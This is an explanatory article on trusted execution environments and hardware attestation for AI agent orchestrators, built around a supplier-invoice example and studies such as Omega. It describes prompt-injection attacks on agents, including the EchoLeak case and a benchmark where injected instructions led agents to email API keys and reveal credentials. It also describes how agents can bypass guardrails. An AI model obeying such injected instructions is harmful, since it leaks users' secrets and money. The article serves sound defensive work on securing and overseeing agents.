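# Trusted execution environments and hardware attestation for AI orchestrators: what they guarantee and what they leave out

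## What an orchestrator does and why its operator must be trusted

An AI orchestrator is a program, usually built around a large language model, that assigns work to AI agents and software tools and passes on or blocks their actions. Many companies run their agents on rented cloud servers, where whoever controls the machine can ordinarily read and change everything on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and the people who administer both. Researchers have proposed running orchestrators inside TEEs so that a customer does not have to trust the machine's operator.

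"Operator" here means whoever controls the machine, including a cloud provider's staff and any intruder who has gained their privileges. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, calling tools as it goes, with little or no human intervention between steps. A sub-agent is an agent that receives its task from the orchestrator. Cloud engineers also use the word "orchestrator" for a different kind of program, such as Kubernetes, that starts and stops containers on servers.

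### What the orchestrator holds

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, an experimental system whose orchestrator starts and schedules the agents, intercepts their operations, and checks their messages to tools and to one another against policies the user has written. An orchestrator commonly also keeps the passwords and access keys the work requires, and its log is often the only record of what the agents did.

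Suppose a company uses an orchestrator to pay its suppliers. The orchestrator reads each emailed invoice and hands it to two sub-agents. A matching agent compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, and an account agent compares the bank details with the company's supplier register. If both report a match and the sum is below a limit the company set, the orchestrator orders the payment through the bank's API. For larger sums, it waits for a person to approve the payment.

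This orchestrator holds the access key to the bank's interface and the password to the mailbox. It relays every message, since neither sub-agent can contact the bank or the other sub-agent directly. It makes the final decision on any payment below the limit, and it writes the log that an accountant would consult if money went missing. It also holds its own instructions, partly as code and partly as plain English in the model's prompt.

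An orchestrator is more exposed than an ordinary payment program because its instructions are in plain English. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a conventional cloud service defines permissions through typed interfaces and narrowly scoped credentials, whereas an agent's effective permissions depend on its system prompt, the user's request and the conversation so far. If the company states the payment limit only in the prompt, someone who can edit the server's memory can raise the limit by changing a few characters, without forging any credential.

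### What an operator can do on an ordinary server

The disk and network encryption that companies routinely use does not protect the orchestrator from its operator, because a program has to decrypt data before it can work on it, and the decrypted copy is then in memory. On an ordinary server, the operating system's administrator can read the memory of any process, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of any virtual machine. Security engineers call this the problem of data in use.

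A dishonest operator of the invoice server could copy the bank key out of memory and order payments from another computer, and the bank would accept them because the key is valid. The operator could alter the code so that the orchestrator replaces the supplier's account number after both checks have passed, or could change only a message, turning the account agent's "no match" into "match". Encrypting the traffic between the agents would not prevent this, because the encryption keys are in the same memory. Bodea and colleagues add that such an operator can replay old messages and can delay or reorder the agents' work. For example, the operator could reuse an old approval for a new invoice. Afterwards the operator could delete the log entry, or rewrite it so that the payment looks like the model's mistake.

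One employee with the right access, or an intruder who has taken over that employee's account, could do any of this even if the cloud company itself is honest.

Adding security software to the orchestrator does not solve this problem. Forough and colleagues observe that prompt filters, output classifiers and sandboxes all run above the layer that the operator controls, so an adversary with enough privilege can bypass them without anyone noticing. Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted or split among several machines, but the survey puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude. That makes them impractical for interactive use of models with billions of parameters, so the remaining option is to protect the computation in hardware.

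### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE keeps a program's memory encrypted and decrypts the contents only when the processor needs them for a computation. The hardware also stops other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, from reading the contents or tampering with them undetected. But a customer who distrusts the operator cannot rely on the operator's claim that the program is running in a TEE. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell (2025) gives the example of a host who lies about it. Attestation solves this problem by having the chip sign a hash of the loaded software with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. A remote party, called the verifier, checks the signature and the hash before handing over any secret.

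TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. An enclave protects part of one application, and the best-known example is Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A confidential virtual machine is protected as a whole, including its operating system. Intel sells this technology as Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. A confidential GPU extends the protection to the graphics processor, where a language model usually runs. Bodea and colleagues and Forough and colleagues both examined one such GPU, NVIDIA's H100.

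| Technology | What it encloses | What stays outside | Use in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Selected parts of one application | The rest of the application, the operating system, all GPU memory | The bank key and the payment routine |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The host's software; GPU memory, unless a confidential GPU is attached | The orchestrator with its libraries and working memory |
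| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | As for TDX | As for TDX |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | GPU memory and the computation on the GPU | Everything on the central processor, which needs TDX or SEV-SNP | The model, its prompt and its output |

Engineers judge such designs partly by their trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Calling a component "trusted" means that the claim depends on it, not that it is reliable. On an ordinary server, the TCB for the claim "nobody can steal the bank key" contains the processor, the firmware, the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the orchestrator itself. SGX reduces the TCB to the processor and the code inside the enclave. A confidential virtual machine also removes the host's software, but adds a complete guest operating system and every program that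 runs on it.

What the TCB includes depends on the claim. The company's supplier register does not affect whether the operator can read the bank key, so it is outside the TCB for that claim. For the claim "payments go to the right supplier", the TCB includes the register and both sub-agents, wherever they run. Bodea and colleagues limit Omega's TCB to the confidential hardware and the runtime that manages the agents. They treat agents, models and prompts as untrusted until Omega has measured them by taking a cryptographic hash, and they exclude external services altogether.

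A small enclave is better in this respect, but it can protect too little. If the company puts only the bank key and the signing routine into an SGX enclave, the operator can no longer read the key but can still alter the code outside that decides which payments to sign. The enclave will sign any payment that code submits. To prevent this, the enclave must also check the sub-agents' findings and the payment limit, and each check makes it larger.

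The company can instead move the whole orchestrator into a confidential virtual machine with little or no change to its code. But Bodea and colleagues note that, by default, all code in such a machine runs with the same privileges, so a compromised agent can reach the code and data beside it. If a bug in the invoice reader lets an attacker take it over with a malformed PDF, the attacker can reach the bank key. Forough and colleagues also note that two SEV-SNP virtual machines cannot share confidential memory, because each has its own encryption key. An orchestrator and a sub-agent in separate machines must therefore exchange encrypted messages.

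The GPU matters because the language model runs there. A confidential virtual machine alone protects the central processor's memory but leaves GPU memory exposed to the hypervisor. The operator could then read the invoice, the instructions and the model's answer on the GPU, even though the orchestrator's own code was protected. With a confidential GPU, data travel encrypted between the two processors and enter a protected region of GPU memory. If the company instead calls a model hosted by an outside provider, the prompt leaves the company's TEE, and the company must also trust the provider's operator.

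### Where the hardware is on offer

Intel dropped SGX from its Core desktop and laptop processors with the 11th generation but still offers it on servers. In a support article last reviewed in June 2026, Intel lists the Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ as current SGX platforms, with up to 512 GB of enclave memory per socket on the Xeon 6. Before the third generation of Xeon Scalable chips, the limit was 256 MB. Forough and colleagues still count limited enclave memory among the obstacles to running a whole agent under SGX, but on current servers their other objections, the overhead of switching in and out of an enclave and the lack of protection for the GPU, matter more. Microsoft offers SGX on Azure's DCsv3 machines, which use third-generation Xeons and have up to 256 GB of enclave memory.

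Confidential virtual machines are spreading faster. According to Intel, every Xeon generation since the fourth includes TDX. Azure opened its newest TDX machines for production use in February 2026. In *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*, a post on Microsoft's confidential computing blog, simranparkhe (2026) promised customers that they would not need to change their application code. Two weeks later, Microsoft announced SEV-SNP machines for US government data at all classification levels (*Announcing general availability of Azure Confidential Computing (ACC) virtual machines*, 2026).

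### Four adversaries

Whether these protections help depends on the attacker. Forough and colleagues distinguish four adversaries, labeled A1 to A4 in order of increasing strength. The order is loose, because a malicious operator (A3) controls the hypervisor while a compromised agent (A4) does not.

The outside attacker (A1) controls no privileged software and works through the inputs. In the invoice example, a fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions for the model to pay a different account, a technique known as prompt injection. A TEE keeps the operator from reading the invoice, but the orchestrator inside may still follow those instructions. In their introduction, Forough and colleagues cite a real example, the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, which used one malicious email to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

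The compromised co-tenant (A2) rents or has taken over another workload on the same physical machine. It cannot command the hypervisor, but it can time the processor's caches or watch for contention on the memory bus and infer secrets from the pattern. The survey also mentions LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one tenant reconstruct another's conversation with a model from data left in shared GPU memory. TEEs block direct reads of memory but only partly protect against inference from timing.

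The compromised agent (A4) is already part of the workflow. If an attacker takes control of the account agent, the agent can report that a fraudulent account number matches the register. Attestation can show the orchestrator which software the account agent was running when it was checked, and an authenticated channel can show that the message came from that agent, but neither shows that the message is true. Omega explicitly assumes that a component behaves as measured once the system has validated it, and does not try to defend against later compromise.

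TEEs are designed mainly to defend against a malicious infrastructure operator (A3), who controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and the hardware configuration. This operator could carry out most of the attacks on the invoice server described earlier. If the orchestrator runs inside a working TEE, the operator cannot read the bank key, change the code undetected, or edit sub-agents' messages sent over properly authenticated channels. The operator can still switch the machine off or deny it computing time, so that suppliers go unpaid. Unless the designers add a separate safeguard, the operator can also restore the orchestrator to an earlier saved state in which it has no record of having paid an invoice. Even when traffic is encrypted, the operator can see when and how often the orchestrator contacts the bank.

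Sources differ on how well hardware enclaves withstand physical access. RAND repeats a claim by Vaultody, a firm that safeguards digital assets, that they are tamper-proof against it. Researchers claim much less. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from Omega's threat model, and Forough and colleagues class invasive ones as a residual risk. The exclusion hardly matters if the attacker is a co-tenant or a distant fraudster, but it does if the attacker is the cloud operator, which has the machine in its own building.

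## What an attestation report proves

Suppose the company moves its invoice orchestrator into a confidential virtual machine at a cloud provider. The company cannot put the bank key in the machine's disk image, because the provider handles the image before the TEE exists and could read the key. It has to send the key once the machine is running. Before sending it, the company needs an attestation report showing that the orchestrator it built is running in a TEE.

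### The exchange, step by step

Chip makers and cloud providers differ in the details, but the exchange usually goes like this:

1. The operator starts the TEE. As code goes into protected memory, the hardware computes a hash of it and of its initial settings. This hash is the measurement.
2. The company's verifier picks a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the orchestrator.
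3. The orchestrator generates a pair of keys inside the TEE and keeps the private key there. It gives the hardware the nonce and a hash of the public key, and asks for a report.
4. The platform returns an attestation report containing the measurement, the platform's version and settings, and the data the orchestrator supplied. It signs the report with its attestation key, a secret that neither the operator nor the orchestrator should be able to read.
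5. The verifier checks the signature and the chain of certificates that links the attestation key to the chip's maker. It then compares each field with the value it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts the bank key so that only the holder of the orchestrator's private key can read it, and sends it.

Each check blocks a different trick.

| What the verifier checks | What the operator could do if the verifier skipped it |
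|---|---|
| Signature and certificate chain | Imitate a TEE in ordinary software and invent the report |
| Platform version and settings | Use a genuine chip with outdated, flawed firmware, or switch on a debugging mode that exposes the TEE's memory |
| Measurement | Load an altered orchestrator that hands over the bank key |
| Nonce | Replay an old report, for example one from a machine that has since restarted with different software |
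| Hash of the public key | Pass on a genuine report together with the operator's own key |

To substitute its own public key, the operator runs the genuine orchestrator in a genuine TEE and places a program between the orchestrator and the company. That program forwards the nonce, collects a valid report and sends it to the company with the operator's key. The signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, so if the company checked only these, it would encrypt the bank key for the operator. The signed report also contains the hash of the orchestrator's real public key, so the company can detect the substitution by checking the key it received against that hash.

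In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried some manipulations of this kind on a working system. It runs an open-source guardrail, which filters what an AI agent receives and sends, inside a Nitro Enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE. Each report contains the measurement of the guardrail program and a hash of the user's message and the agent's answer. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

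These trials show that the software follows its design. They do not cover an attacker who has stolen an attestation key and can sign any report. They also do not cover misconduct by Amazon, because the researchers assume its hypervisor measures the code correctly and protects the keys. A report from this system therefore protects users against the agent's developer but not the cloud operator.

### Who vouches for what

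*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The machine being examined is called the attester, and the contents of its report are called evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by releasing a secret. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure software and sign evidence. A reference value provider supplies the values the verifier should expect. The verifier and the relying party each have an owner, who writes the policy for its decisions.

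In the invoice example, the virtual machine is the attester and the chip maker is the endorser. The company can fill the other roles itself. It built the image, so it knows the expected measurement, and its key server can check the report and release the bank key.

The bank might also want to refuse payment orders from an orchestrator that has not passed a check. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In the "passport" model, the orchestrator sends its evidence to a verification service, gets back a signed result and shows that to the bank. In the "background-check" model, it gives the evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the service. Either way, the bank's decision depends on the service, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. If the cloud provider runs the service, the bank is trusting the provider again. The bank can reduce this risk by first asking the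 service to attest to its own software.

A manufacturer's certificate also covers every chip of a given type, which may include machines a customer doesn't want to trust, such as one in an attacker's workshop. Birkholz and colleagues point out that someone with physical access to a device can attack it in ways that a remote attacker cannot. They suggest that a customer either store the keys of particular machines or run its own endorser for the machines it owns. A company that rents from a cloud provider can do this only if the provider gives it a reliable list of machines.

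### The exact claim

If every check succeeds, the company can conclude that a genuine platform running the stated firmware version loaded exactly this code into a TEE, and that this public key belongs to that code.

The part about the key depends on the software as well as the hardware. The platform signs whatever data the software supplies, without checking whether it is the hash of a key or whether the private key stays inside. The company can draw its conclusion only because it knows that the program generates the keys in protected memory and never exports the private one. Jin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their hash of the message and answer. Users can rely on it because the code that computes it is public and the measurement shows that this code was loaded.

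The nonce proves only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values in a report may be much older than the signature, and that the machine's state may change immediately after signing. An orchestrator that started in March can produce a fresh report in June, but the measurement in it describes what the hardware loaded in March.

The platform can also establish freshness by adding a signed timestamp, but that requires a clock the operator cannot change, and according to Birkholz and colleagues many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the protected area. Alternatively, a separate service can regularly send both sides a new identifier, which the attester includes in its evidence. This avoids the need for a new nonce for every check, but an attacker can replay a report until the identifier expires.

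### SGX's two identities

In a confidential virtual machine, the measurement usually identifies one particular build. With Intel's SGX, the verifier can choose which of each enclave's two measurement registers to check. According to *Innovative technology for attestation and sealing* (2013), MRENCLAVE identifies the enclave's code and data, and MRSIGNER identifies the authority that signed the enclave.

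The processor calculates MRENCLAVE while it builds the enclave, by hashing a log of the construction that includes each memory page's contents, position and access permissions. When the enclave is complete, the processor fixes the value, and nothing the program does later can change it. MRSIGNER is the hash of the public half of the developer's signing key. The report also includes the product number and security version number that the developer gives each enclave.

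A company that checks MRENCLAVE accepts a single build. Each update, even a one-line security fix, produces a new value that the company has to approve. If it checks MRSIGNER instead, it accepts every build that the same developer signed, and it can use the version number to reject old ones. This makes updates easier, but anyone with the signing key can write an orchestrator that leaks the bank key, and the verifier will accept it. A company that buys its orchestrator from a vendor and checks only MRSIGNER is trusting all of the vendor's future releases and the vendor's ability to keep its signing key safe.

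The same choice arises when an enclave "seals" data, which means encrypting it for storage with a key that the processor derives from one of the two identities. Intel calls this choice an important decision for the developer. If the orchestrator seals its payment history to MRENCLAVE, the next version cannot read it without extra software. If it seals the history to MRSIGNER, later versions of the same product can read it, including a malicious version signed with a stolen key.

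### From a hash to reviewed source code

A measurement is a 32- or 48-byte hash, which doesn't show what the program does. Forough and colleagues stress that attestation evidence is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret the code identity in it. If the company gets the expected hash from the operator, a successful check shows only that the operator is running a program of its own choosing.

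The verifier could compile reviewed source code and calculate the measurement itself. Jin and colleagues expect users of their guardrail to do this. It works only if every build of the source produces the same bytes, which ordinary build tools do not guarantee. They often insert the date or local folder names, or include files in a varying order, and a different compiler version may produce different instructions. The confidential-computing software vendor enclaive warns customers that different builds or versions of an enclave have different MRENCLAVE values.

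A reproducible build removes this variation by fixing the version of every tool and library and stripping out dates and local paths. An outside reviewer can then read the source, compile it and publish the hash, and a customer who trusts the reviewer can use that hash without compiling anything. The customer still depends on the reviewer's skill and on the compiler and libraries used in the build. Engineers are still working on a standard way to distribute such hashes. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists one proposed format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which was in its tenth numbered draft in early 2026.

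Another approach is to publish the software images in a register that anyone can inspect. The best-known example is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company publishes the measurements of all code running on PCC in an append-only log, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. A phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log can read it.

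This makes it hard to give one person a special version of the software. A version that recorded a particular journalist's requests would have to appear in the log before that journalist's phone would use it, and researchers could then examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* accompanied the release of tools for studying the system. But phones may start using a release before anyone has examined it. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of its entry in the log or when a relevant update is available, whichever comes first. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the whole system, because Apple publishes all the binaries but only some of the security-critical source code.

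*PCC* (2024), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that attestation gives PCC's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple designs the chips, certifies each server's keys, writes the software and operates the original data centers. If someone at Apple could certify a key held outside a genuine server, they could use it to sign a report containing the measurement of an approved release. The public log would not reveal the forgery, because the report would match a real entry.

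Apple has some safeguards against this. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks that precede certification. Ernst & Young also examined Apple's statement about the controls on its PCC provisioning system for the year to April 2026, and Apple (2026) has published the report. These safeguards rely on people and procedures, and a phone cannot check them when it sends a request.

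In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there uses at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. A single dishonest or careless vendor should therefore not be enough to fake one of these components. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept. It said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

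The invoice company does not need a public register for an orchestrator it builds and checks itself. A register is useful if the company buys the orchestrator from a vendor with many customers, because each customer can check that it is getting the same software as the others.

### What the hardware does not measure

A customer who has read all the measured code may still not know everything that affects the program. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in Confidential AI's own product, a version of Kubernetes that runs in confidential virtual machines. The attestation report covers only the software present when the virtual machine starts. Kubernetes starts containers later, so two groups of containers on the same machine have the same attestation even if they run different programs. If the key server relied on that report alone, any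 container on the machine could obtain secrets intended for another.

After launch, an orchestrator often loads much of what determines its behavior, including its system prompt, payment policy, model weights and the plug-ins that connect it to tools. If none of these is in the launch image, the operator can replace them without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues leave the developer's agent out of the measurement to keep its design secret, so their reports show which guardrail ran but not which agent it was guarding.

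Many systems let developers add later items to the measurement through registers that software can update after launch but cannot set freely. Each update replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new item's hash, so no program can erase an earlier item. Birkholz and colleagues call the general approach layered attestation, in which each layer of software measures the next one before starting it. This works only if every layer measures the next one correctly. A bug in the program that loads plug-ins, for example, could let an attacker load a plug-in without recording it.

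The measured program can also put a hash of the item in the report field that holds the nonce and the public key. Confidential AI suggests using this field to bind run-time information to a report, but notes that the information has to come from a source inside the trust boundary. If the operator's control software supplied the container's name, the platform would sign that name even if it was wrong.

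Measuring every file would still not reveal an attack on the running program. If a fraudster takes over the orchestrator with a malformed PDF, as in the earlier example, the hardware's record of what it loaded does not change, so if the company asks for another report, it will get a fresh, valid one with the usual measurement. The fraudster may also be able to use the orchestrator's private key, in which case the encrypted channel leads to the fraudster. Once the company learns of the bug, it must install a corrected version and stop accepting the old measurement.

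Designers can make such attacks harder. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail, and they suggest letting the developer later load only prompts that cannot execute. Apple's PCC servers run only code on a signed list that nobody can change while the server is running, and they block programs from generating new code. But some PCC settings can vary during operation. ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' published documents, lists a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties" in Apple's revised PCC guide. The list of approved code covers a setting only if the software that reads the setting also checks it.

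### The payment policy inside and outside the measurement

Suppose the company's payment policy is a short file with two rules: both sub-agents must report a match, and a person must approve any payment above $5,000. The orchestrator's code reads the file and enforces the rules.

In one version of the system, the launch image contains only the code, and the orchestrator reads the policy from a disk that the operator attaches. The operator raises the limit to $500,000 and deletes the requirement for the account agent's approval. The attestation report is still accurate, but its measurement covers only the launch image, so it matches the value the company expects. The signature, platform version, nonce and public key are also correct. The company sends the bank key, and the orchestrator pays an $80,000 invoice into a fraudster's account without anyone's approval.

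In another version, the policy is part of the launch image. Any change to the limit changes the measurement, and the company's verifier refuses to release the key. The operator can still start the altered orchestrator, but it cannot pay anyone. But the company has to build a new image and approve its measurement each time it changes the limit. It must also stop accepting the old measurement. Otherwise, after the company lowers the limit to $2,000, the operator could start the earlier image and restore the $5,000 limit.

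The company could avoid these rebuilds by putting only its public key in the image and having the code accept any policy the company has signed. The operator then couldn't write a policy but might be able to supply an old one, so the orchestrator would also need a reliable way to tell which version is current. It would be simpler for the company to check the report and then send the policy with the bank key over the encrypted channel. The measurement then shows that the orchestrator contains the code to enforce a policy, and the company knows which policy it sent.

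All of this assumes ordinary code enforces the limit. If the limit is only an instruction in the model's prompt, measuring the prompt shows which instruction the model received, but not that the model will follow it.

### Omega's differential attestation

Omega, the experimental agent system from Munich and Lisbon, also produces evidence about individual results, so a user can check which model, policy and input led to a particular answer. Measuring everything again for each request would be slow, since attesting the model alone took Bodea and colleagues 15.6 seconds. They instead use what they call differential attestation, measuring the rarely changing parts only once, keeping the results, and adding hashes of whatever is new.

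When Omega starts, the chip measures only a small program called the trusted monitor. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads Omega's kernel. A virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many PCs, records the hash of each. Startup continues only if the hashes match reference values stored in the monitor. Omega also checks the GPU's own attestation report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.

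A new user first sends a nonce. Omega generates a key pair for a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. Omega then asks the chip for a report containing the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of Omega's new public key. The hash of the GPU's report prevents the operator from substituting a report from another GPU. The user checks everything, completes the exchange and can use the resulting key for all later requests.

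Each request contains the user's policy and another nonce. The first time a user calls an application, Omega fetches its code, its model, the provider's policy and any adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize a model. It hashes each of these and keeps the hashes in protected memory. After the application runs, Omega hashes the input, the user's policy and the result. It then returns the result with the differential report, which combines the new hashes, the stored hashes and the nonce.

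If the invoice company used Omega, it could link a payment decision to one invoice, one policy and one version of the model. A mismatch in the model's hash would show that Omega had used a different model from the one the company approved. However, Omega completes the report after the application has finished. If the application has already sent the payment order to the bank, the company learns of the mismatch after the money has left, unless the bank waits for the report before paying.

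### What the Tamarin proof covers

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with the Tamarin prover, a program that analyzes every possible run of a security protocol, with any number of participants, and either proves a property or looks for an attack. Their model gives the attacker full control of the network. The attacker can read, change and discard any message, but cannot break the encryption. They proved two properties:

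- **Platform attestation.** If a user accepts a key after attesting the platform, then a valid Omega instance, in the configuration the user checked, established that same key. The attacker never learns it.
- **Differential attestation.** If a user accepts a result after checking the differential report, then an Omega instance in the checked configuration had already computed that result for that request. It used the application, model, data and provider's policy that the request required, and the attacker never learns the request or the result.

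The analysis took about 200 seconds on a server. For the invoice company, the second property rules out an operator who changes "no match" to "match" on the way back or returns yesterday's approval for today's invoice.

The proof assumes that the attestation hardware and its certificates work correctly for both the virtual machine and the GPU, so it does not cover an attacker with a stolen attestation key. It also assumes that the connection between Omega and the registry that holds the applications and models is secure. Bodea and colleagues make no claim about availability, because an attacker who controls the network can always discard every message. They also modeled platform attestation and request execution separately, so Tamarin did not check them as a single protocol.

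In the model, the attacker can take over participants and publish their secrets. An attacker who took over a user would learn that user's requests, but the two formulas in the paper make no exception for this case. The model presumably excludes it in some other way.

A proof about a protocol also does not cover mistakes in the program that implements it. In the second property, a correct result means the one the measured software produced, which could still be a bad decision about an invoice. Bodea and colleagues ran their experiments without trusted boot, the chain of startup checks that the platform report depends on, so their tests did not exercise the whole protocol they had proved secure.

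## Attested orchestrators that have been built and measured

When Bodea and colleagues gave every agent its own confidential virtual machine, each machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's SEV-SNP allows only about 500 of them on one server. They designed Omega to run many agents inside a single confidential virtual machine while keeping the agents isolated from one another.

### Three privilege levels in one machine

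SEV-SNP can divide a confidential virtual machine into numbered privilege levels. Software at level 0 has the most power and decides which pages of memory the other levels may read or change. Omega's design uses three levels:

- **Level 0** runs the trusted monitor, which sets the memory permissions.
- **Level 1** runs the platform software, which handles storage, networking and the GPU, and the agent orchestrator, which starts the agents and checks what they do.
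- **Level 2** runs the agents and the language model.

Each agent has its own address space and no direct access to the network or the disk, so its tool calls and messages have to go through level 1. The model runs as a separate program with its weights in its own memory, where the agents cannot copy them. Its calculations run on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode.

This design would split the invoice company's orchestrator in two. In a sample application from Bodea and colleagues, a "coordinator agent" reads the user's request, queries the model for the next step and delegates work to another agent. The coordinator runs at level 2 and has no more privilege than the agent it directs. The part that Omega calls the orchestrator runs at level 1 and applies fixed rules without using a language model. If a malicious invoice misleads the coordinator, level 1 can still block the payment.

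However, the trusted part is not especially small. Bodea and colleagues built the platform on Linux and wrote the orchestrator in Python. A serious bug at level 1 could expose every agent in the machine, whereas separate virtual machines would contain some of the damage.

The measured prototype lacked both trusted boot and the separation into privilege levels. The experiments measured how fast the agents, the policy checks and the confidential GPU run together, but they do not show whether a compromised agent could break out of level 2, because the prototype had no hardware barrier there.

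Bodea and colleagues estimated that adding the missing barrier would cause a delay of 0.03% or less of the total time. A round trip between levels takes about 0.01 milliseconds, and an agent in their tests made three calls to Omega at startup and two in each later turn. The estimate covers switching between levels but not trusted boot.

### How the policy engine checks an action

Agents in Omega reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), both common standards. When an agent sends a message, the policy engine at level 1 extracts the destination, the function and its arguments, and compares them with the user's policy. If the policy allows the action, the engine forwards the message. Otherwise, it returns an error, and the agent can try something else. Agents cannot use a tool that the policy does not mention.

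The engine does not restrict an agent's queries to the model. Bodea and colleagues reason that a bad plan does no harm until the agent acts on it, and that the agent can act only through tools and other agents.

An agent's provider writes a policy as a template, and the user fills in the values. A compiler then translates the policy for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates such rules. One of the paper's examples requires the user's approval for every money transfer. The invoice company could extend it like this:

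```
banks := ["company_bank"]
accounts := [accounts in the supplier register]

pay :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, banks)
     ∧ functionIs("transfer")
     ∧ isInList(argVal("account"), accounts)
     ∧ le(numCalls("transfer"), 1)
     ∧ (le(argVal("amount"), 5000) ∨ userAllows("transfer"))
```

The rule allows a payment only if it goes through the company's bank to an account in the supplier register. It permits only one transfer, so a hijacked agent cannot split a large payment into many small ones. The last line requires a person's approval for any amount over $5,000. If a fraudster's email persuades the coordinator to pay an account outside the register, the engine blocks the transfer.

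The rule would still allow a $4,900 payment to a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. The matching agent is supposed to catch this, but Omega's policy language cannot refer to what another agent reported earlier. The company would have to pass the matching agent's result to the bank tool as an argument. The coordinator would fill in that argument, and the fraudster may have misled the coordinator. Requiring a person's approval helps only if the person also sees the amount and the account, because the `userAllows` condition takes only the name of the function.

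### The cost of attestation

Bodea and colleagues timed each step of Omega's attestation, averaging over 100 runs. If the steps run one after another, they add about 26 seconds to the first request and 0.2 seconds to a repeated request.

| What Omega attests | Time | First request | Later request, same model and agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | Yes | No |
| Language model | 15.6 s | Yes | No |
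| Agent | 1.6 s | Yes | No |
| Input and result | 0.2 s | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **25.7 s** | **0.2 s** |

The saving comes from differential attestation. If the invoice company replaced an agent but kept the model, attestation for the next request would take about 1.8 seconds. A company that processes invoices all day would hardly notice the first delay, but it matters more to a service that starts a different model for each customer and shuts it down after one question.

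### Speed and memory

Bodea and colleagues ran their main speed test on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100. The agents ran Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use realistic websites to shop, manage accounts and post on forums. The researchers left out two of the six sites because of technical problems.

The researchers compared Omega with three other setups, which respectively gave each agent its own container, ordinary virtual machine or confidential virtual machine. The first two used the GPU without its confidential mode. The startup times below for containers and Omega are derived from the researchers' reported ratios.

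| | Containers | Ordinary virtual machines | Confidential virtual machines | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | About 0.03 s | 6.5 s | 18 s | About 0.1 s |
| Time until the model's first output | 20.4 ms | 22.7 ms | 31.8 ms | 31.3 ms |
| Omega's delay per turn, relative to this setup | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5–20% shorter | – |

Omega was faster than separate confidential virtual machines mainly because it starts agents quickly and lets them exchange messages through shared memory. Messages between agents arrived three to seven times faster than over the other setups' web connections. When agents were idle, Omega also needed less than a tenth as much memory as separate confidential virtual machines.

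Bodea and colleagues write in their introduction that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential deployments. That is roughly true of ordinary virtual machines but not of containers, which many companies use for their agents. Much of the gap with containers has little to do with confidentiality, since ordinary virtual machines were also about a quarter slower than containers, judging by the same figures. The comparison also leaves out the time Omega spends on measurements, so a customer's first request would take much longer than these results suggest.

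In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud, agents in Omega waited about as long to start work as agents in containers. In the slowest 1% of cases, agents in separate confidential virtual machines waited about 20 times as long.

### The attack benchmark

To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use MCP. They wrote new attacks and gave the agents imitation tools that reported any harmful calls. Each of the five scenarios had 20 user requests and a malicious instruction in the model's context. They ran each scenario ten times with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

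| Attack | Example | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Emailing the user's API keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Multiple tool invocation | Buying two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
| Resource access violation | Reading a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Displaying the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
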